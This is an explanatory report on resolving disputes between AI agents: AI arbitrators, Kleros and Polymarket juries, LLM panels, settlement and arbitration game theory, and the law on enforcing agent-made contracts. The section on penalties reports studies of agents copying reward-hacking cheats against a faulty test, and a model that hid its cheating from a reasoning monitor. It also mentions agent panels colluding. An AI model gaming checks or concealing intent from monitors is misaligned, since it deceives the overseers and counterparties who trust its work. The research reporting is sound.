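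The American Arbitration Association (AAA) says its AI Arbitrator makes cases 20% to 25% faster and at least 35% cheaper. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, which the association published before the launch, gave the same figures and attributed them to early testing. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the tool had produced no award by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The savings figures therefore come from tests, and no later count of awards appears to be public.

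Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* reports another of the association's projections, that a typical low-value case will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. That would be a cut of 40% to 50%, about twice what the tests showed, but the process would still take weeks with either reduction.

The rate at which human arbitrators change the outcome in the draft would be a more useful number. If they almost never changed it, the drafts might be very good, or the arbitrators might be deferring to them. Finding out which would require an independent check of the same cases.

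The association also sells a Resolution Simulator, which one party can use alone to get a non-binding prediction based on its own submission. *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* recommends the simulator for preparing settlements. A retailer could use it to see whether a claim is worth filing, though the prediction would rest on only the retailer's account.

*DRAssist* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) gives language models a similar supporting role in disputes over car insurance and internet domain names. The system picks out the facts, the points of disagreement and each side's arguments, and arranges them in a structured summary. Language models then help to resolve the dispute, but a human judge makes the decision.

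### Jurors with money at stake

Kleros uses paid volunteers instead of professional arbitrators. The parties name Kleros in their contract and put the money at stake under the control of a program on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Anyone who wants to be a juror deposits Kleros's own digital tokens. When a dispute arises, software draws jurors at random, and someone who deposits twice as many tokens is twice as likely to be drawn for each seat. The jurors read the evidence and vote, and the option with the most votes wins. Jurors who voted for it share the fees and receive part of the deposits of those who didn't.

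Suppose three jurors, each with one vote, hear the dataset dispute and can either refund the retailer or pay the data firm. The fees total $30, and each juror has $20 at risk. If all three agree, each earns $10. If they split two to one, each of the two in the majority earns half the fees and half the loser's $20, or $25 in all. One juror's payoffs are:

| | Both others vote "refund" | The others split | Both others vote "pay" |
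|---|---|---|---|
| **Vote "refund"** | $10 | $25 | −$20 |
| **Vote "pay"** | −$20 | $25 | $10 |

This juror's vote changes the result only in the middle column, where the juror earns $25 either way. The payments reward a correct vote only when the other two jurors have already decided the result.

Let q be the probability that each of the others votes "refund", independently. Voting "refund" instead of "pay" then changes the juror's expected earnings by

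30q² − 30(1 − q)² = 30(2q − 1).

This is positive when q is above 1/2. The quality of the labels doesn't appear in the formula, so evidence affects the juror's earnings only through the juror's guess about how the others will vote.

Kleros relies on the truth being the easiest answer for jurors to agree on without talking to each other. The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that people often coordinate by choosing whatever stands out. This approach works when the evidence is clear. Suppose that both answers are equally likely at first and that each juror independently reaches the right one 80% of the time. If the others vote honestly, a juror earns $10.80 more on average by voting honestly than by voting against its own view. But if every juror expects the others to always vote for the seller, each earns the most by doing the same, whatever the evidence shows.

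A careful juror may also lose money. Suppose one juror reads the agents' messages and finds that the retailer's agent had asked for labels a human reviewer would accept, which favours a refund. But the juror expects the others to skim the evidence and see that 20,000 rows arrived on time, leaving each with only a 30% chance of voting "refund". Voting "refund" would then earn $1.60 on average, and voting "pay" would earn $13.60. After spending longer on the evidence, the juror gives up an average of $12 by voting for what it shows.

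Appeals can correct this. A party that loses can pay for a new jury of twice the size plus one, so three jurors become seven, then fifteen. Kleros bases the earlier jurors' rewards on the final ruling, so the careful juror is better off voting "refund" if an appeal is likely to end that way. At $10 a juror, the first two appeals would cost $70 and $150, which could be worth paying over an $800 sale but not over a $50 one. The voting and appeal periods can make a case last for weeks. The larger juries also have the same incentive to guess what others will think, and that incentive is strongest when an order is ambiguous.

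### Language models against token holders

Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested whether language models could replace a similar kind of jury, the one used by Polymarket, a site where people bet on events and someone has to declare what happened. A participant proposes an outcome and deposits a bond. If nobody objects within a set period, the outcome stands. If a dispute reaches the final stage, holders of a token called UMA vote on it, and those with larger stakes have more votes.

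In one market, traders bet over $200 million on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit in public before July 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers but no tie, and traders disagreed about whether this was a suit. The vote went to "No", and many traders objected that a few large holders had decided it by taste. No record of what Zelenskyy wore could have settled the dispute, because the terms of the bet didn't define a suit, just as the retailer's order didn't define "accurately labelled".

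Wen and colleagues took 259 markets that had closed after at least one dispute. For each market, they gave five models the rules and web search, told them to use only information from before the final decision, and asked each model for the outcome three times. They counted the majority answer as the model's answer.

| Model | Matched the final outcome | Same answer in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
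| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

The top three differ by only four markets, which is too few to rank them. GPT-4o was the least consistent, with about 11% of its runs disagreeing with its own majority answer. A party that lost a dispute decided by a model this inconsistent would have good reason to ask for a second run.

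However, a model can answer consistently and still disagree with the official outcome. Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times in 249 markets but matched the outcome in only 231. It therefore disagreed with the outcome every time in at least 18 markets, and running it again would not have revealed a problem in any of them.

The match rate isn't an accuracy rate either, because the official outcome may be wrong. It may also be a matter of opinion, as with the suit, where a match would show only that the model agreed with the voters.

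Other features of the test could have made it too easy. The only safeguard against later information was an instruction in the prompt to ignore it, so a search could still have returned a news story that gave the result. Wen and colleagues don't report how often the outcome was "No", so a program that always gave the most common answer might also have done well. Some of the markets may never have gone to a vote. The typical history in the study is "proposed, disputed, proposed, resolved", and a first dispute on Polymarket normally leads only to a new proposal. If nobody challenged that second proposal, the answer was probably clear by then.

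The models in the test date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much more capable. But even a better model would still lack enough evidence in many commercial disputes. A web search can usually show what happened in Polymarket's disputed events, since almost a third concern sports and a fifth concern politics, but it can't show whether the labels in a private file are right.

Wen and colleagues also asked four models to predict which markets would end in a dispute, given only the rules and dates. The test had 549 disputed markets and 549 others, so guessing would be right half the time. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 57% of the time, and GPT-4o 40%. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mostly from conflicting or late reports of events rather than from the wording of the rules. Another possible explanation is that the models failed to notice bad wording. If so,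 it would be risky to rely on a model to warn two agents that their contract is ambiguous.

### Panels of language models

GenLayer, another blockchain network, lets a contract put a question to several language models. Each of the network's validators, the computers that confirm transactions, runs a model its operator chose. For each question, software picks a small group of validators at random and makes one the leader. The leader's model reads the contract and the evidence and proposes an answer. Depending on the contract, the other validators either work out their own answers and compare them with the leader's, or only check that the leader's answer meets stated criteria. If a majority approves, the answer stands unless someone pays for an appeal to a larger group.

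The choice between the two kinds of check matters in a close case. A model that only checks whether "refund $300" is reasonable may approve it, but might have approved "refund $500" just as readily. The result then depends heavily on which validator the software chose as leader.

The case for a panel rests on the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If five models each decide 90% of disputes correctly and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right in more than 99% of disputes, because three or more of the models will be wrong in the same dispute only 0.9% of the time.

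Language models learn from much of the same text, however, and may misread a dispute in the same way. Suppose 8% of disputes have a feature that misleads all five models. Each model can still be right 90% of the time, but the panel will be wrong in at least 8% of disputes, and adding more models of the same kind won't lower that minimum. Wen and colleagues report how often each model missed the official outcome, but not how often the models missed it in the same markets, which is the most important information for designing a panel.

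In the dataset dispute, the data firm had already used a panel of this kind, since it relied on agreement among its own models. If another panel of models upheld the labels, the retailer would get more of the evidence it had already rejected, whereas a person who relabelled a random sample would provide new evidence.

### Systems built for agents

eBay, the card networks and the American Arbitration Association developed their procedures for people and companies, and none of the figures above comes from a dispute between AI agents. Kleros and Polymarket know their users only by blockchain addresses, so some of those users may well be software, but nobody has separated out their cases. The complaints court in Ng and Shen's simulated market did judge language-model agents, with the advantage of an accurate record of every trade.

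Abba Baba (2026), a marketplace where agents hire each other, has built a system for disputes between them. When a buyer's agent opens a dispute, the system freezes the money in escrow. Five seconds later, a program checks the evidence. If the seller delivered nothing, or if the records show that it delivered on time and met the agreed criteria, the program decides by fixed rules. If the agents disagree about quality, Claude Haiku, a small and cheap model from Anthropic, reads the evidence and recommends a refund, payment or a split. If the model is unavailable or its confidence is too low, an administrator decides.

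The default period for opening a dispute is only five minutes, because the company expects agents to move straight to their next task. A buyer that wants time for a person to check the work can set a longer period, such as 72 hours. The five seconds allowed for evidence could be a bigger problem, since a slow seller's agent may have submitted nothing when the program starts.

The fixed rules have a flaw, at least as Abba Baba describes them. They compare a hash of the seller's proof of delivery with a hash of the agreed criteria. A file of reviews would never have the same hash as the order for it. If the seller sends back the hash of the criteria instead, the two will match whether or not the work meets the criteria.

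Encryption limits what the model can judge. If agents encrypt a delivery so that only the buyer and seller can read it, the platform receives only a hash and whatever each side chooses to submit. In the dataset sale, Claude Haiku might receive the retailer's claim that 12% of the labels are wrong and the data firm's claim that its models agreed, but none of the reviews, so it could do little more than judge which claim sounded better.

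An earlier version of Abba Baba's system sent larger disputes to five randomly chosen agents, who voted over 48 hours. The company dropped these panels because they locked up the money for two days over jobs worth as little as $25, and because groups of agents could agree to support each other. It says the panels produced no better outcomes than a single AI verdict, but doesn't report the number of cases or the error rate for either. The current version runs on a test network, where the money has no real value, so agents have had little reason to cheat.

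Circle, the company behind the digital dollar USDC, plans to use panels to settle disputes over AI agents' work. EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* reports that Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, outlined the project in October 2026 for Arc, the company's blockchain network. If a person or an agent hired another agent and disputed the work, AI jurors or arbitrators would examine it alongside human arbitrators and decide with them whether the worker got paid. Allaire mentioned staking as one safeguard, so the jurors might face some of the same incentives as those at Kleros. He didn't present the service as already available, and the article doesn't explain what would happen if the human and AI arbitrators disagreed.

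## How fees, penalties and decision rules change behaviour

Few sales between agents will come before a panel or a model, but how the two sides expect a dispute to be decided can affect every sale. For instance, a buyer that expects to lose will accept a poor settlement or drop its complaint. The most important questions are whether a victim files a claim and whether the prospect of a claim makes a breach unprofitable.

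### When a victim files

Let p be the victim's chance of winning, c the compensation, f the filing fee and d the fine for a failed complaint. If a winner doesn't get the fee back, filing pays when

pc − f − (1 − p)d > 0, or p > (f + d)/(c + d).

In Ng and Shen's simulated market, a victim paid a fee of 1 to file a complaint with the court, received 3 in compensation if it won and paid a fine of 2 if it lost. Filing therefore benefited a victim on average only if its chance of winning was above 60%, or above 50% if the court returned the fee to winners. Ng and Shen don't say whether it did.

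The victim's original loss doesn't appear in the formula, because the goods are gone whether or not it files. But the cost of preparing the complaint raises the threshold, from 60% to 70% if collecting the evidence costs 0.5. If collecting it costs 2, filing never leaves the victim better off, even when it is certain to win.

Fees and fines are supposed to discourage bad claims more than good ones, but they can do so only if good claims win much more often. If rulings were close to random, honest victims and opportunists would be almost equally likely to win, and a fee high enough to deter the opportunists would deter the victims too.

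### The price of a small claim

Stone's draft protocol sets the filing fee at 10% of the deal's value. The fee is between $1 and $100 for deals up to $1,000, which go to panels of AI arbitrators, and between $50 and $1,000 for larger deals, which go to human arbitrators. It is nominally non-refundable, but a filer that wins gets all of it back. A filer that loses forfeits half the fee if it brought new evidence, and the whole fee if the claim was frivolous. The losing side also pays the arbitrators 2% of the deal's value, with a minimum of 50 cents.

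On the $800 dataset, the fee is $80. If the retailer brings new evidence and loses, it pays $40 of the fee and $16 for the arbitrators, or $56 in total. A claim for a full refund is worth filing if the chance of winning is above 56/856, or about 7%, so these charges hardly discourage it.

Staff time is a bigger obstacle to small claims, because only a principal or its authorised delegate may file. The last column of this table assumes that filing takes $5 worth of someone's time, which the filer doesn't recover. Each row assumes a claim for the full price, supported by new evidence.

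| Value of the deal | Fee | Loss if the claim fails | Chance of winning needed | With $5 of staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $800 | $80 | $56 | 7% | 7% |
| $50 | $5 | $3.50 | 7% | 16% |
| $10 | $1 | $1 | 9% | 55% |
| $5 | $1 | $1 | 17% | Never pays |
| $1 | $1 | $1 | 50% | Never pays |

The agent that noticed the fault could probably write the claim for a few cents, but it isn't allowed to file. A delegate could save time by handling many small claims together, although the draft still ties each dispute to the log of a single transaction.

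Stone also suggests a limit on filings, to stop a rich firm from harassing another with repeated claims. Each principal could file disputes over no more than 0.5% of its transactions in the past 30 days. Read literally, that bars a buyer with fewer than 200 transactions a month from filing at all. If all its buyers were below that threshold, a seller could cut corners on 10,000 $5 jobs with little risk of a dispute.

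The rule for late decisions also affects who files. An AI panel has four hours to decide, and the draft's schedule refunds the buyer if the panel misses that deadline. A frivolous claim over the dataset would then cost the retailer $96 if the panel ruled on time and win it $800 if the panel was late, so it would be worth filing if panels were late more than about 11% of the time. Elsewhere the draft recommends a different response to a missed deadline, which is to keep the money in escrow and appoint another panel.

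### When a penalty deters a breach

Suppose careful labelling costs the data firm $300 more than cheap labelling, and the firm loses its $800 if the retailer notices the bad labels, files a claim and wins. If the chance of all three happening is r, the firm loses $800r on average by labelling cheaply. The penalty deters it if this loss is more than the $300 it saves, so r must be above 37.5%.

Each step lowers r. If 80% of buyers notice bad labels, 70% of those file, and 75% of those win, then r is 42% and cheap labelling doesn't pay. If a higher fee reduces the share that files from 70% to 60%, r falls to 36% and cheap labelling pays again, although the penalty hasn't changed.

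Careful sellers may lose disputes too. Let r₁ be the chance of losing the payment after cheap work and r₀ the chance after careful work. With a penalty D and a saving S, the full condition is

(r₁ − r₀)D > S.

With r₁ at 42% and r₀ at 10%, the expected penalties differ by 0.32 × $800 = $256, less than the $300 saved. Raising the penalty to $1,000 restores deterrence, but a careful seller then loses an average of $100 per sale and may raise its prices or leave the market. A more accurate decider would avoid that loss.

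Buyers' incentives also limit deterrence. If every seller is careful, no buyer has reason to pay for a check, but if nobody checks, sellers can label cheaply. Suppose a check costs $40 and always reveals the truth, and a buyer who finds cheap labels always recovers $800. Checking is worthwhile only if more than 5% of sellers label cheaply, since 0.05 × $800 = $40. Cheap labelling is worthwhile only if fewer than 37.5% of buyers check. In the only equilibrium of this game, sellers label cheaply 5% of the time and buyers check 37.5% of the time.

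If sellers who cheat face an $800 fine, paid to the marketplace, buyers need to check only about 19% of the time to keep sellers indifferent. Buyers therefore check less, and sellers still cheat 5% of the time. Halving the cost of a check to $20 does reduce cheating, to 2.5%. The parties can also avoid the problem by making a check part of the order, so that the buyer can't skip it, as in the version of the dataset sale with a named reviewer.

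### Any award, or one side's offer

How an arbitrator sets the award affects what the parties propose. In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator may choose any figure. *A Comparison of Arbitration Procedures for Risk Averse Disputants* (Armstrong, 2004) analyses a model in which the award is a weighted average of the arbitrator's own view and the midpoint between the two sides' proposals. If the view and the midpoint count equally, a retailer claiming money from a data firm can raise the award by $25 by asking for $100 more, and the firm can lower it by $25 by offering $100 less. Armstrong shows that the proposals then move apart without limit, however much the parties dislike risk. If the arbitrator ignores the proposals, neither side gains by exaggerating.

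Parties who expect an arbitrator to compromise can also hold back concessions while they negotiate, which labour economists call the chilling effect. *An Analysis of Dual-Issue Final-Offer Arbitration* (Powers, 2015) traces one proposed remedy, final-offer arbitration, to a 1966 article by Stevens. Each side submits one figure, and the arbitrator must choose one of the two. Stevens expected that the fear of losing to a more reasonable offer would bring the sides together. Major League Baseball uses this method for salary disputes, and some US states use it for police officers and firefighters, who may not strike.

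Steven Brams and Samuel Merrill showed in *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration* (1983) that the offers stay well apart. Suppose the data firm offers a refund of a, the retailer asks for b, and the arbitrator picks the one closer to a private view of what is fair. Neither side knows that view, but both know its probability distribution, with cumulative distribution F and density f. The arbitrator picks a if the fair figure is below the midpoint m = (a + b)/2, so the expected refund is

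aF(m) + b[1 − F(m)].

The firm chooses a to make this as small as possible, and the retailer chooses b to make it as large as possible. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives

F(m) = ½(b − a)f(m) and 1 − F(m) = ½(b − a)f(m).

The right-hand sides are equal, so F(m) must be 1/2, and the midpoint is the median of the arbitrator's possible views. Putting 1/2 back into either equation gives

b − a = 1/f(m).

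If the retailer asks for $1 more, it gains $1 in the half of cases where the arbitrator picks its offer. But the midpoint between the two offers rises by 50 cents, so the retailer loses some cases it would have won, and each costs it the whole gap between the offers. When the arbitrator's view is hard to predict, it is less likely to fall within those 50 cents, so the retailer loses few such cases and the offers end up further apart.

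For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, f(m) is 1/(σ√(2π)), so the gap is about 2.5σ. If both sides expect a refund of around 35% of the price, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the gap is about 25 points. The firm offers 22.5% and the retailer asks for 47.5%, or $180 and $380 on the $800 dataset. If every figure in some range is equally likely, the two sides name opposite ends of the range.

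### How the two methods affect settlement

The gap may still help the parties settle before the hearing. In the example, final-offer arbitration gives the retailer $180 or $380 with equal probability, an average of $280. A conventional arbitrator who ignored the proposals would also award $280 on average, but with a standard deviation of $80 instead of $100. Parties that dislike risk would accept a wider range of settlements, called the contract zone, to avoid the more uncertain procedure. Armstrong concludes from his model that final-offer arbitration should work better.

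Evidence from labour disputes, however, favours conventional arbitration over final-offer arbitration. Using estimates of how arbitrators decide, Bazerman and Farber calculated larger contract zones under conventional arbitration. *Risk and Information in Dispute Resolution* (Kong, Silveira and Tang, 2025) studied public-sector wage disputes in New Jersey and found that conventional arbitration passes less information from the parties to the arbitrator but still performs better, because the arbitrator is free to choose the award.

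Brams and Merrill later proposed combining the two methods in *Binding Versus Final-Offer Arbitration* (1986). If the arbitrator's figure lies between the offers, the closer offer wins. Otherwise, the arbitrator's figure becomes the award. The retailer then gains nothing by asking for more when the arbitrator already favours a larger refund than it requested. When the distribution is symmetric with a single peak, both offers converge on the median. Armstrong reported in 2004 that this and other alternatives did not seem to have come into use.

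Many disputes involve more than one number, such as a refund and a discount on the next order. The rules may let the arbitrator choose between the two sides' offers on each issue separately, or require the arbitrator to choose one side's whole package. Powers shows that the package rule brings the offers closer together. If each issue has a standard deviation of 10 and the correlation between them is 0.5, the offers on each issue are about 22 apart under the package rule and 25 apart when the arbitrator decides the issues separately.

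These gaps depend on how well the parties can predict the arbitrator. If the arbitrator were a language model that anyone could run, each side's agent could give it the evidence a thousand times and see how much the awards varied. The more they varied, the further apart the offers would be. If they varied little, a hearing would hardly be worth the fee, because both sides could already predict the award.

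### Settling with private information

Settlement is harder when each side knows something the other doesn't. Suppose only the retailer knows the smallest refund it would accept, and only the data firm knows the largest it would pay. A deal is possible whenever the firm's maximum is above the retailer's minimum, but the retailer has reason to overstate its minimum and the firm has reason to understate its maximum.

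Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no procedure can guarantee a deal whenever the firm's maximum price exceeds the retailer's minimum, if both sides are free to refuse and nobody adds money from outside. Their theorem assumes that the two figures are independent and come from continuous, overlapping ranges. Both sides would do best to be honest if the retailer received the firm's maximum and the firm paid only the retailer's minimum, because neither could improve its own price by lying. But if those figures were $300 and $200, someone else would have to supply the $100 difference.

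If the most one side will pay and the least the other will accept are each equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $400, the best possible procedure produces a deal only when the first figure exceeds the second by at least $100. It achieves about 84% of the possible gains. A confidential language model that compares the two sides' terms can't do better, because either side can lie to it. This limit depends on each side being able to walk away after it learns its own figure. If the parties bind themselves in the original contract, before they know what a settlement will be worth to them, suitable payments can in theory avoid the loss.

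### When a mediator does as well as an arbitrator

Private information about the strength of a case raises a different problem, because it affects what both sides would get in a fight. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) studies this for wars between states, but its model also fits a commercial dispute. For example, two firms might contest $1,000, of which $200 would go on court costs. Each firm has a 60% chance of having a strong case, and only that firm knows whether it does. If both cases are strong or both are weak, each firm gets $400 in court. If only one is strong, that firm gets $700 and the other gets $100.

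A proposal to split the money equally every time would fail. A strong firm expects 0.4 × $700 + 0.6 × $400 = $520 in court, so it would refuse $500. A settlement mediator can do better by asking each firm in private how strong its case is and then following a published rule:

- If both report weak cases, it proposes $500 each.
- If one reports a strong case and the other a weak one, it proposes $700 and $300 two times in three, and $500 each otherwise.
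- If both report strong cases, it proposes $500 each with probability 4/9. Otherwise it withdraws, and they go to court.

When a firm with a strong case receives the equal proposal, it can't tell what the other firm reported. It can infer a 1/3 chance that the other firm's case is weak, so it expects (1/3) × $700 + (2/3) × $400 = $500 in court and has no reason to refuse. Claiming to be strong makes court more likely, so a firm with a weak case averages $420 whether it lies or tells the truth. If both firms report honestly and accept the proposals, they avoid court 80% of the time.

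An arbitrator whose decisions bind the firms would instead award $633 to a strong firm against a weak one. A mediator can't propose that figure, since the strong firm would infer that its opponent was weak and go to court for $700. But the mediator's mixture of $700 and $500 also averages $633, and both keep the firms out of court 80% of the time. Hörner and colleagues prove that the mediator and the arbitrator are equally effective for every combination of costs and probabilities in their model.

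Direct talks can keep fewer disputes out of court. If the firms tell each other how strong their cases are, a strong firm facing a weak one insists on $700 every time. This gives weak firms more reason to bluff, so two firms that both claim to be strong must go to court more often to deter bluffing. Under the best arrangement that gets both firms to tell the truth, they avoid court only 70% of the time.

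The result assumes that the mediator is neutral, has no information of its own, keeps the reports confidential and can commit to withdrawing even when a deal still looks possible. Hörner and colleagues argue that a mediator that cannot make this commitment may do no better than direct talks. A human mediator may find it hard to give up on a deal, whereas a program could follow the published rule automatically.

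The arbitrator in this model is also weaker than most commercial arbitrators, because each firm can refuse arbitration after learning how strong its case is. If both firms had signed an arbitration clause beforehand, the arbitrator could award each of them $500 and keep them out of court every time. The equality therefore applies to disputes where the firms had not agreed on an arbitrator in advance.

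*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) tested a simplified form of mediation with human volunteers. People reported their strength more honestly to a mediator than to each other, and were more willing to admit weakness. But they reached peaceful outcomes no more often, even when the mediator was a computer following the best possible rule and the volunteers knew the rule.

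The court example shows why such a rule is fragile. A strong firm offered $500 expects exactly $500 in court. If even a few weak firms claim to be strong, the chance that its opponent is weak rises above 1/3, and the strong firm does better to refuse the offer. Casella and colleagues found that participants' departures from their best choices usually cost them little but caused much more conflict. A mediator could leave some margin for such mistakes, but this would lower its success rate when everyone behaves as the theory assumes.

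### Whether AI agents respond to penalties

All these models assume that the parties weigh expected gains and losses. When an AI agent breaks an agreement, its principal pays the penalty. The penalty can deter the agent if the agent takes that loss into account, or if the principal responds by changing the agent's instructions or replacing the agent.

Agents respond to some clear payments. The models that Tewolde and colleagues tested cooperated much more when a contract automatically charged defectors. Ng and Shen's market experiment is harder to explain. When mediation was available, their honest agents never defected, even in trades they made without the mediator. Yet despite the penalty, agents using the same model broke about a fifth of the contracts that came due, perhaps not always on purpose.

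Ng and Shen also cite a 2025 study by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues of public-goods games in which players could pay to punish each other. Models without step-by-step reasoning contributed 69% to 94% of the time, while reasoning models contributed 27% to 63% of the time and explicitly worked out that free-riding was profitable. The reasoning models may have behaved as the deterrence condition predicts when punishment is unlikely.

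*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents are less likely to copy another agent's cheating when they see that it was rejected. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether it had been accepted.

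Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When working alone, 7% of its agents cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a later experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw the cheat still cheated too. In another experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents also read that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author.

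Vaid suggests that when a cheat is accepted, others learn both that it is allowed and how to do it. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission, but others can still see the method. If that is right, publishing a ruling that explains how a seller passed the automatic checks with bad work might teach other sellers' agents to do the same.

The agents did respond to what they expected the system to accept. Vaid told agents who could see no teammates' work that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents that had an empty record and no such message, 4 of 68 cheated. The model mattered as well. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

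These experiments don't test the deterrence condition directly. The agents saw what happened to a teammate, but faced no stated penalty of their own. In most of the experiments, correct code failed the faulty test and the automatic check rejected it too, so an agent that expected its cheat to be rejected had nothing to gain by being honest. A seller's agent that can get paid for honest work has more to lose. A direct test would vary the agent's own penalty and its chance of being caught, and measure whether breaches fell where the formula predicts.

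Penalties during training may also teach an agent to hide its misconduct. Vaid cites Baker and colleagues (2025), who used a monitor to read a model's written reasoning and penalised signs of cheating. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention in its reasoning. A seller's agent trained this way might breach just as often but leave less evidence, which would make penalties less effective because they depend on detection.

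## Whether a decision binds the people behind the agents

A penalty deters a breach only if someone can collect it. Suppose the retailer is in Maine, the data firm is in France, and the retailer paid its $800 in advance. Their agents accepted terms that send disputes to arbitration, and an arbitrator has ordered the data firm to return $560. If the firm refuses, the retailer has to ask a court to enforce the award. The firm can then argue that it never agreed to arbitrate, that the retailer has named the wrong company, or that the arbitrator left the decision to a machine.

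### How an agent makes a contract

US law on contracts between machines is older than today's AI agents. Nearly every state has enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. Under section 14, enacted in Maine as *§9414. Automated transaction*, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew what they did or reviewed the terms. The principal's intention comes from its decision to program and use the software. A firm therefore cannot escape a contract its agent formed just because no employee read it.

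UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law, adopted a similar Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It binds nobody until a country enacts it. The parties may agree on a procedure for attributing automated actions, for example by accepting a marketplace's rules. Otherwise, the law attributes an action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. UNCITRAL's guide to the law suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. An unexpected result doesn't change who the action is attributed to.

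An optional article softens this rule. A party can't rely on the other side's automated action if the other side could not reasonably have expected it and the party relying on it knew or should have known that. If the retailer's agent had offered $80,000 for the $800 file, the data firm would have trouble enforcing that price. An arbitration clause in a seller's standard terms is much easier to foresee.

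These rules settle whose act it was, but they don't displace the law of agency, so a principal can still dispute what it authorised. A retailer that told its agent to buy data for up to $1,000 may not have meant to let it give up the retailer's right to go to court. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* notes that courts had yet to apply common-law agency principles to autonomous AI systems. A principal can also ratify an unauthorised deal, perhaps by keeping and using the data. Stone's draft protocol avoids the question of authority by having each principal sign an arbitration mandate itself before its agent starts trading.

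### The arbitration clause

The Federal Arbitration Act, the main US arbitration statute, covers a "written provision" in a contract involving commerce. It doesn't require a signature, and US courts have long enforced clauses that people accepted with a click. E-SIGN, a federal statute on electronic signatures, prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because electronic agents made it, as long as the agents' actions are legally attributable to the person to be bound. A clause that two agents accepted and stored as text should therefore count as written, though apparently no court has yet decided such a case.

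International enforcement depends on the New York Convention of 1958, which requires courts in its member countries to respect an arbitration "agreement in writing". The Convention describes this as an agreement signed by the parties or contained in an exchange of letters or telegrams. In 2006 UNCITRAL recommended that courts treat this description as examples rather than a complete list. A separate treaty on electronic communications covers these agreements and recognises contracts made by automated systems, but it was in force in only 18 countries when UNCITRAL adopted the Model Law.

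Elsewhere the answer depends on national law. It helps the retailer that its opponent is in France, where an international arbitration agreement needs no particular form. A stricter court might want evidence that the two companies, not just their software, had exchanged the text. The Legal Context Protocol could help prove which text the agents accepted, but not that either agent had authority to accept it.

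US courts, rather than arbitrators, normally decide whether the parties formed an arbitration agreement. A firm that denies its agent's authority can therefore force a court hearing before the arbitration has properly begun. In a dispute over an $800 sale, the other side may give up rather than pay for that hearing.

### Who has to pay

An arbitration award must be made against a party that legally exists. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), which draws on an analysis by Gamma Law, explains that AI systems have no legal personhood in the United States. They can't own property or take on obligations, and a court can't order software to pay damages. An agent may control a wallet containing $10,000, but the money belongs to somebody else. UNCITRAL similarly treats automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality.

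This causes little difficulty when the principal is a known company. But an agent may trade through a blockchain address that nobody has linked to a person. When a human agent conceals whom it works for, the common law usually lets the other side hold the agent personally liable. When the agent is an AI, there is no such person to hold liable. The retailer might bring a claim against the company that built or hosted the agent, but it would need a separate legal ground.

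Under the New York Convention, a court may also refuse to enforce an award if the losing side did not receive proper notice. Kotecha's draft protocol sends notices to the other side's agent, and a firm could plausibly argue that it never received a message its agent ignored. A contract can reduce this risk by naming a human contact and stating when a notice counts as received.

Some principals are known but judgment-proof, meaning they have few or no assets a court can reach. If the data firm is a shell company with $100 in the bank, a $560 award costs it at most $100. In the earlier deterrence example, careless work raised the chance of losing a dispute by 32 percentage points, so the expected penalty would be $32, against $300 saved by labelling cheaply. A buyer dealing with such a firm needs a deposit, insurance or a guarantee from the marketplace before the sale.

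### Whether the arbitrator must be human

Some countries require a human arbitrator. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) cites Article 1450 of the French Code of Civil Procedure, which reserves the role for a natural person. That article is among the code's rules on domestic arbitration, so its effect on international cases is less certain. Dutch and Scottish law also require an individual. The US Federal Arbitration Act, passed in 1925, doesn't address the point, probably because its drafters didn't think it necessary.

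Disputes over human arbitrators who used AI will be more common. John LaPaglia, who buys computer games, brought competition-law claims against Valve, which runs the Steam store, and lost in arbitration in January 2025. He asked a federal court to cancel the award, partly because the arbitrator had allegedly "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI. Reynolds describes his evidence in *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*. The 29-page award came 15 days after the final briefs and allegedly contained facts that were not in the record. The arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT for other writing and wanting to finish before a trip. LaPaglia's side also asked ChatGPT whether the text looked AI-written. Valve replied that none of this proved the arbitrator had used AI, since people also make factual mistakes and write oddly.

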